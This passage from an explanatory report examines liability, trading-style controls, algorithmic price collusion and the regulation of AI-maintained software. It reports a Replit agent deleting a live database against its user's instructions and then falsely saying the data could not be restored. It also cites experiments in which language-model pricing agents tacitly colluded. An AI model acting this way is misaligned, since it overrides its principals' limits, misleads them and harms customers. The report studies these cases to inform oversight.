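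The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write them into national law, but many will be late. In a September survey, Baird (2026) counted three states that had finished and twelve with draft laws, while Reed Smith found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria published its draft only on 23 October, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The delay matters because people generally can't rely on an EU directive against a private company until their own country has enacted it, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

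### Strict liability or negligence?

The directive imposes strict liability, which means the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. Its recitals describe strict liability as "the sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern technological production. The California Senate's analysts defend negligence law, which makes people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. They argue that the threat of paying for careless design, testing or deployment gives companies a direct financial reason to invest in safety.

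The economist Steven Shavell explained the main difference between negligence and strict liability in 1980, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the maker of an AI agent earns €150,000 a year from it, and the agent's errors do €200,000 of damage to outsiders. An additional check would cost €50,000 and cut the damage to €120,000. Because the check prevents more damage than it costs, a careful maker would install it, and both rules encourage the maker to do so. Under negligence, a maker that installs the check has taken reasonable care, so it keeps €100,000 and the victims bear the remaining damage. Under strict liability, the maker pays €170,000 for the check and the remaining damage, and so loses €20,000 a year. It then has to charge more, improve the agent or withdraw it.

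Supporters of strict liability think this is right, since a product that doesn't earn enough to cover the harm it causes may not be worth having. Supporters of negligence reply that the agent may be worth far more to its users than they pay for it, and that its maker shouldn't have to pay for accidents that reasonable care wouldn't prevent.

Negligence is particularly hard to apply to agents, because a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have tested, and there is little settled practice to compare with. Strict liability suits agents better in this respect. But liability under the directive is less strict than the name suggests, because the product has to be defective, and judging whether software is as safe as people may expect is often much like judging whether its designers were careful enough.

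### Should the AI system itself be liable?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots should eventually become "electronic persons" that are responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters of legal personality point out that companies have it despite having no minds. If an agent had its own legal status and money, victims could sue it alone, without having to work out which of several firms had made the error.

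Critics see legal personality for AI systems as a way for firms to escape liability. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves. The California Senate Rules Committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who have profited from AI systems might "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation". UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

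In the onion case, if the agent were a legal person with €50,000 in its account, the wholesaler could recover at most that much of its €260,000 bill, while the chain, which wanted the onions and chose the agent, would owe nothing. Supporters could require every such agent to carry insurance, but a government can require the chain or the software firm to insure the agent without making it a person, just as drivers insure cars. For ordinary business agents, the critics have the better argument.

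Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that if future AI systems have goals of their own, the right to own property and make contracts would give them something to lose by fighting people. This argument depends on systems being far more independent than an agent that places orders, and it has little to do with compensating victims.

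### What the rules miss

The clearest gap concerns financial loss. An agent that loses a family's savings through bad trades, or unfairly charges some customers more, may do serious harm without injuring anyone or damaging property. Victims then have to rely on contract law, consumer law, discrimination law or ordinary negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it, as Taylor Wessing notes.

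Model developers are harder to hold liable than the companies that use their models. Under the Product Liability Directive, a model developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either the developer or the software firm. But the developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the software firm's instructions. In the case of the missing certificate, the developer would argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes and that the software firm should have blocked uncertified purchases. That argument will often be fair, but it leaves unclear how bad a general-purpose model has to be before the model itself counts as defective.

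Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. According to the European Union's recitals, however, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to reconcile the two. If they interpret the defence broadly, laboratories could escape liability because people understand so little about their models.

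The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm builds an AI model covered by this exemption into a paid product, the firm is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developer is not. This protects volunteers and university researchers, who could hardly afford to insure every use of their work. But an injured person may have nobody to sue except a small firm that has gone bankrupt. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but the directive doesn't require them to.

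Businesses have to negotiate their own protection. A large supermarket chain can ask its software firm for a higher cap on damages, access to the agent's records and a promise to cover certain losses. A corner shop that subscribes to the same agent online will probably have to accept the standard terms.

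## What do the rules for trading and pricing algorithms teach?

For well over a decade, software has traded shares faster than anyone can follow, so financial regulators have already tried many of the controls that people now propose for AI agents. Their rules deal mainly with software that malfunctions. Pricing software raises a harder problem, because it can harm customers while working as its owner intends.

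### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a botched software update caused it to make millions of unwanted trades and lose more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

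Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had turned on the old function. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

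When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

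Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. A monitoring screen showed the growing position but not the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to the router. Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders in about a second.

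Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The router followed fixed rules and had no AI. An agent that plans its own steps could fail in more ways, but a company would have just as little time to react.

### What the trading rules require

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, which the agency adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's announcement of the penalty (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. A broker has to do four things:

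1. Block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit.
2. Block orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.
3. Keep a written description of these controls and review how well they work at least once a year.
4. Have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The EU's rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), have applied since January 2018 and cover more of an algorithm's life. A checklist from the Dutch regulator, the AFM, lists them in order. A firm first tests an algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm then introduces it cautiously, with limits on, for example, the size of its orders. While the algorithm trades, automatic controls block abnormal orders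 and staff monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem.

The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders. To cancel only some of them, it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and lines of responsibility. It also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Senior management has to approve the resulting report. The firm remains responsible for an algorithm even if it bought the software from someone else.

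Knight needed to disconnect the router, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so. A kill function alone would not have saved Knight, because it cancels orders that are still waiting, and Knight's orders were executing almost immediately.

The evidence that such rules work is limited. The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the router failed, and Knight had concluded that it complied. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After an earlier accident in October 2011 cost almost $7.5 million, Knight made changes that would prevent only that particular error. The SEC believes that a simple second check of the update could have averted the disaster, which is plausible but is a judgement about one case.

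Controls partly worked in a later accident. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators, who fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, found that the trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings without reading them all. It is not known how many smaller errors such controls stop, because blocked orders rarely become public. But the two cases support automatic limits more than they support warnings, self-assessments or signed certificates.

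### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Two petrol stations on the same road can each win customers by undercutting the other, which usually pushes prices down. But if each expects the other to retaliate, both may keep their prices high without discussing it. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could learn to do this by themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices in each situation. A situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous round, so the table had 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated the entry it had just used:

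new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* is the speed of learning, set to 0.15 in the main experiment, and *δ* is the weight given to future profit, set to 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to rely on their tables. They couldn't communicate, knew nothing about the market and had no instruction to collude. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

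Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profit on a scale from 0%, the profit under normal competition, to 100%, the profit if a monopolist set all the prices. Two programs reached 85% on average, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, most of the extra profit disappeared.

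Retaliation is effective in this market because it can take away more profit than a seller gains by cutting its price. With prices scaled so that each unit costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is 1.47 and earns each seller about 22 per round, while the monopoly price is 1.92 and earns each about 34. A seller that drops its price to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41, a gain of 7. If the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, the seller loses about 11, which is more than it gained.

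The main objection is that the programs took too long to settle. With medium settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds, or more than a year and a half at one round a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel add that the competitors had to use the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, even though a different pricing rule would have earned more. They argue that such close coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement, and see no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms that aren't built to collude.

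### Language models need no practice

The objection about time is weaker for language models because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both.

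One set of instructions repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The difference looked harmless, but the first set led to substantially higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given that set also wrote more in their plans about avoiding price wars. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had in the original run.

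They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profit rose less, to about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When they had earlier asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no, so a seller would learn very little by asking it the same question.

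Real competitors differ more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
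| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or data weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The result for three sellers suggests that adding a competitor does not always lower prices.

The way a company connects a model to its market can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets every customer. In this market, 25 of 28 pairings of conventional learning programs settled near the competitive price. Language model agents that set a price every round, after seeing the full record of their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw only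 a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines prices.

All these markets are simulations, and there is much less evidence from real ones. Keppo and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations which found that pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. That fits the theory of tacit collusion quite well. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that firms which adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster, but better forecasts of what customers will pay could also explain this.

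### What competition law covers

US and EU competition laws prohibit competitors from agreeing on prices. In general, a seller may watch a rival's prices and decide independently to match them. If two shops' pricing agents learned to avoid price wars without any contact between the shops, an authority would struggle to find an agreement to prosecute.

The largest case so far involved much more human coordination. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and the US government accused the company of using competing landlords' confidential data to help them keep rents high. In autumn 2026, a federal court approved settlements that provide nearly $360 million for renters, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The money comes from landlords accused of fixing rents through the software, according to Law360's *Renters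 Seek Final OK For $360M RealPage Antitrust Deals*.

RealPage also settled with the federal government. Under the terms proposed in November 2025, its software could no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate current rents, and could train on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. RealPage argues that this settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over. A group of states disagrees, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Since settlements don't set precedents, the main legal questions remain open.

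California changed its statute instead of waiting for the courts. AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

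Two grocers that subscribe to the same pricing agent, which reads both shops' public prices, might well be using a "common pricing algorithm" under California's law, but they would break the law only if there were an agreement or coercion. If each grocer built its own agent, the definition probably wouldn't apply. The law is therefore well suited to another case like RealPage but does little about the behaviour that Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues observed.

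Legislators could go further and prohibit the high prices themselves, but a court would then have to know the competitive price. In experiments, researchers know it because they wrote the formula for demand. In a real market, it depends on costs and customers' preferences that even the sellers only estimate. Restricting data is more practical, and the drop from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment offers some support for it. However, a rule on confidential data would still let agents read every price on a rival's website. Authorities can also ask more of companies. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

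### Which controls carry over

Controls like those in the market access rule would have helped the supermarket chain whose agent ordered 400 tonnes of onions in 40 separate lorry-loads. A check for duplicates could have stopped the second or third order. A limit of €50,000 a night on purchases from any new supplier would have stopped the eighth, and the chain would have lost about €15,000 instead of €180,000. The limit has to work outside the agent, and it has to block the order, because a warning at three in the morning would have been as ineffective as Knight's 97 emails.

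Other controls depend more on how financial markets work:

| Control in finance | Use for a general business agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on total spending or exposure | Carry over well wherever the agent's actions have a price. They don't help with an insulting email or a deleted file. |
| Testing, a second person's check and gradual introduction | Carry over well, though no test market can include everything a general agent might do. |
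| Limits on abnormal prices | Work for onions, which have a market price, but not for a one-off consulting contract. |
| Cancelling all outstanding orders | Carries over only in part. A company can withdraw the agent's access at once, but no exchange can cancel the offers it has already sent. |
| Annual self-assessment and certification | Easy to copy, but Knight passed its own assessment. |
| A licensed firm that answers for the algorithm | The law can make the deployer responsible, but most companies have no licence to lose and no inspector who visits. |

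It is harder to tell whether real-time monitoring would work for AI agents, because people would have to keep up with an agent that does many different kinds of work.

None of these controls would reliably catch tacit collusion, because every price could be within its limits and every agent could be working properly. A company can reduce the risk by keeping rivals' confidential data away from its agent. It can also test the agent against copies of itself and other pricing programs, and record the agent's instructions, data and update schedule. But it can't see whether prices across the town have stopped falling. An exchange records every order from every trader, so a regulator can look for such patterns in share trading. For groceries, an authority would have to collect the prices itself and obtain the shops' costs.

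## Who answers for software that an AI system keeps changing?

Knight Capital's disaster began with a routine update to a program that still contained a function nobody had used for nine years. Old software often has parts like this because people keep changing it long after its authors have left. AI agents can now change it faster than any team of people. The seller of a program generally remains responsible for it, regardless of who or what edits the code, but may no longer know what the code does.

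### From fault report to release

To fix the invoicing program's 29 February crash, a maintenance agent edits a separate copy of the program and runs tests that check whether known inputs still give the expected results. If a test fails, the agent revises its edit and tries again. It then submits a merge request, or pull request, to add the edit to the main version. A person or another program reviews the request. After the merge, an automatic process builds the new version and deploys it to customers.

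Some agents also maintain running programs. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, examines the records a program produces as it runs, corrects the code, restarts the program and tests it again. Codex regularly works on a single task for more than six hours, often at night.

Companies decide how much an AI system changes their software without a person involved. At Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, a testing program feeds unusual input to parts of the software around the clock. It sends any fault it finds to Claude, which submits a correction for a person to review. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that about 100 billion test runs had led to around 15 merge requests. A person can read 15 requests properly, but would have difficulty doing so with thousands.

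### How understanding gets lost

Suppose a customer of the invoicing firm needs tax rounded differently, so in March an agent adds a special case. In June, a monthly report no longer matches the invoices, so the agent adds a correction to the report. In October, an update to an outside library changes how it rounds, and the agent adjusts the correction until the tests pass. An engineer approves each change within minutes, and each is reasonable on its own. But the monthly total now depends on code in three places, and nobody at the firm could explain why.

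Programmers have used the word "debt" since 1992 for the extra work that hasty code creates later. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. The developers in the study said that agents produced changes faster and in larger pieces than reviewers could inspect. The agents also tended to add new layers of code instead of reorganising the existing code, even when they had written it themselves.

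A team can build up a lot of this debt without noticing. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' experience, points out that the debt can stay hidden while the code works and the tests pass. Code review reveals it only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as its behaviour. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* had stopped trying to understand faulty code and gave it back to an agent, relying on tests to catch mistakes. That may work for years if the tests are good, but taking over the code becomes steadily harder for a person.

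Most of this evidence is self-reported by developers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies still measure whether people understand a particular piece of software. Teams also lost track of their code long before AI, as Knight's did, so agents have probably sped up an old problem more than created a new one.

### Rewriting a whole program

Agents can also replace all of a program's code at once. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that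 had not yet been released.

Around 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two other copies reviewed every line. They saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching mistakes and read a lot of the code himself, but nobody could have read it all in the time available. Bun now has roughly 780,000 lines of Rust, and reading them once at 400 lines an hour would take 1,950 hours, or about a working year.

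GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent. Using AI, automated tests and human review, it moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust in about 14.5 weeks and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The work went through 128 merge requests. If these carried all of the code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot for one reviewer. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) explains that a rewrite of this size wasn't feasible for GitHub before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and recalls that programmers long regarded rewriting from scratch as a classic way to ruin a software company.

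A rewrite can preserve people's understanding of the code. Sumner had Claude keep the old structure almost line by line, so that anyone who knew the Zig version could follow the Rust one. Bun also already had a set of tests that few companies match in thoroughness, with more than a million individual checks that didn't depend on the language the program was written in.

Even so, the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Another arose because Claude had left a placeholder number where a calculation belonged. This reduced the number of file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. Every test had passed despite these faults. But the new version also fixes 128 faults from the old one.

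### How good are the changes?

One way to judge a change made by an AI system is to ask whether the people who maintain the program would accept it. METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The AI agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

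A newer benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), tests for the same thing with better models. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks based on the projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. The grading criteria include requirements that the instructions leave out, such as correcting a fault both where it was reported and in a similar part of the program that shares it. The best model at the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

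A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and the others get partial credit for the criteria they meet, so a score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would accept 49.1% of the changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, though its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%. The company believes that models are still poor at predicting the long-term consequences of their changes, which is a serious weakness in maintenance.

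Tests over several rounds of change support this. In *SWE-CI* (2026), agents maintained programs, and regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work, became more frequent as the rounds went on. Each regression tended to do less damage, possibly because the agents solved the easy problems first and then made many small attempts at the hard ones. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) had four leading models build on earlier changes written by either an agent or a person. The models more often did worse when they built on an agent's code. Standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was that the agent's earlier change had slightly altered what the program did. The experiment covered only two changes in a row, so it can't show whether the effect builds up over hundreds.

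Records from real projects are more favourable. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers later reversed 1.1% of the changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That was 32% below the rate for human changes, which implies a human rate of about 1.6%. For another agent, OpenHands, the rate was 34% above the human one. Developers may give agents easier work, and they reverse only the changes whose faults they notice. A lower rate can also produce more faults in total if an agent makes more changes. If a person made 1,000 changes and an agent makes 2,000, the number reversed rises from about 16 to 22.

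The worst failures can come from an agent's permissions rather than its code. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools, deleted the live database of an app it was building for Jason Lemkin, a software investor. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin said he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his approval. After the deletion, the agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but an ordinary rollback brought it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate live and development databases automatically. Agents have improved a lot since then, but a better one with the same access could still have deleted the records, because Lemkin's main protection was an instruction.

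### When does a change make a new system?

EU law tries to distinguish ordinary maintenance from changes that require a new assessment of the product. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk AI system after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

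Suppose an agent maintains a high-risk system, such as a CV-screening tool. The agent corrects an error in how the tool reads employment dates, and the tool starts to rank people with career breaks lower. If the change affects the tool's compliance and the provider had not planned for it, the provider has to repeat the assessment. Providers of hiring tools do this themselves, so the work is mainly testing and paperwork. If a bank that uses the tool had its own agent make the change, the bank would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

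None of this applies to the invoicing program if it contains no AI. The Act covers AI systems, and being edited by an AI agent doesn't make a program an AI system.

The exception for planned changes could be very useful to companies that rely on agents. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A provider might therefore plan to retrain the CV tool every quarter and specify how far its results may change. It is less clear how specific a plan for other kinds of maintenance has to be. The sentence "an agent will correct faults" would cover almost any change without setting a limit. The European Commission promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* to issue guidelines on substantial modification during 2026.

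Nannini and colleagues concluded in April that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers past cases might gradually change how it ranks applicants. If the provider can't connect the change to a cause, it can't show that it had planned the change, or that the system it assessed is still the one in use. The conclusion is persuasive, but the high-risk duties have been postponed, so the provider of a hiring system has until December 2027 to solve the problem.

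A maintenance agent's changes are easier to trace than the recruitment agent's, because software teams record every edit, with its date and author, and can return to any earlier version. But the record shows which lines changed, not how the program's behaviour changed, and Bun's faults show how much the two can differ. To trace drift, a provider would have to run the old and new versions on the same cases and keep the results.

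### Five years of security repairs

The invoicing program does come under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, if customers install it on their computers. The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, but generally not services that people use only through a website. The manufacturer, meaning the company that sells the product under its own name, must set a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter.

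During the support period, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities (weaknesses that attackers can exploit) without delay and normally provide security updates for free. It must also test the product's security regularly and keep a list of its software components. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the end of the support period if that is later. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and the maximum fine for serious violations is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

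The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, and it also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification.

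These duties apply whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The invoicing firm is therefore responsible for its agent's changes, and it faces a legal risk if its engineers no longer understand the program. If the firm sells a copy in January 2028, it will normally have to support the program until at least January 2033. By then, the company behind its maintenance agent may have raised its prices or withdrawn the model. The firm would still have to correct vulnerabilities without delay, in code that its engineers may never have read.

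The 24-hour deadline is awkward too, because it starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. If an agent detects an attack and fixes the fault early on a Saturday, the firm's staff may not find out until Monday. The Act contains no rule on whether an agent's discovery counts as the firm's knowledge. Judges disagreed over a similar question about what a trading company knew when its software made the trades. A cautious firm would have the agent alert staff immediately.

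The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance with its security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Unlike the AI Act's definition, this one has no explicit exception for planned changes, although the recitals give some weight to what the manufacturer foresaw. A security update that reduces risk without changing the purpose does not normally count, according to the recitals, but a new feature might. A program sold before 11 December 2027 is exempt from most of the Act until someone substantially modifies it, so an agent that adds a way to pay invoices online could bring an old program under the full rules without anyone intending it.

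### Two ways to approve changes in advance

Medical regulators faced this problem earlier, because a diagnostic program can improve with new data but regulators can't fully review every new version. In October 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency agreed on five guiding principles for "predetermined change control plans". A plan should be limited to specific changes, take account of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent and cover the device's whole life. The principles are not binding, but US law has allowed the FDA to approve such plans since December 2022, and a manufacturer needs no new approval for a change that follows an approved plan.

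The FDA expects a plan to describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan for a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner, provided the program still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover using the program to look for tumours, because that is a different purpose.

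The rules for vehicles focus on the manufacturer's procedures. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to have a management system for software updates. In the EU, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. An authority inspects the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved in the vehicle, such as the brakes or emissions. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. Otherwise, it can record its reasoning and go ahead.

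The regulation also requires a manufacturer that sends updates over the air to inform the vehicle's user, make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish the update, and be able to restore the previous version or put the vehicle into a safe state if the update fails. Identification numbers link the approved software to the rules it has to meet, so an inspector can check whether a car is running an approved version.

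Neither system fits an AI-maintained program perfectly. A medical-device plan works best when the manufacturer knows what it will change, but nobody can predict all of next year's faults. The vehicle rules can handle unexpected repairs, but they depend on the manufacturer recognising which updates matter. Bun's translated code looked right and passed its tests, so reading a change and judging it harmless is not enough. A good maintenance plan would sort changes by type, as carmakers do, and set measurable limits for each type, as the FDA does.

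### A plan for the invoicing program

The table shows what such a plan could look like. The numbers are only examples, and a firm would have to adjust them to its own risks.

| Type of change | What has to happen before full release |
|---|---|
| Security update to an outside library | All tests pass, and the old and new versions give the same results on 10,000 past invoices. The new version then runs for 24 hours at 5% of customers. |
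| Correction of a reported fault | As above, except that results may differ on the invoices the fault affected. The agent adds a test that fails on the old version, and an engineer explains the change without the agent's help. |
| Change to tax rules, bank details or access to invoices | The plan does not cover it. An engineer leads the work and the firm reassesses the risks. |
| Change to the tests, the past invoices, the plan or the agent's permissions | The agent has no access to these. Only a person can change them. |

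A library update might change how the program rounds half a cent, from always rounding up to rounding to the nearest even number. The 5% tax on a €12.50 item is 62.5 cents, which the old version would round to 63 cents and the new one to 62. Under the plan, this difference stops the release even if an agent or a tired engineer considers a cent trivial. Someone then has to find out which method the tax authority accepts.

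The 29 February fault is in the second row. The agent's correction may change results for invoices dated that day, but if it also moves the due date of an invoice dated 31 January, the comparison will reveal it. If crashes increase among the first 5% of customers, the program that manages releases restores the old version without waiting for the agent or an engineer. The firm could also count how many of the flaws the agent introduced remain months later. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) does this for open-source projects by checking for each flaw in the latest version.

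A plan also has to limit the total amount of change. If each update to the CV-screening tool is allowed to reduce its accuracy by half a percentage point, 20 updates could reduce it by ten points without breaking the rule. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally assessed, not only with the previous one.

These steps cost money, and a program with a few hundred customers may not justify all of them. A 24-hour trial also delays urgent security updates, leaving 95% of customers exposed for another day. The firm could allow a shorter trial while an attack is under way, as long as it can undo the update. The FDA approves such plans in advance for medical devices, but no authority would approve this one. The plan would mainly help the firm control its agent and show afterwards that it had been careful.

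### Code without a commercial maker

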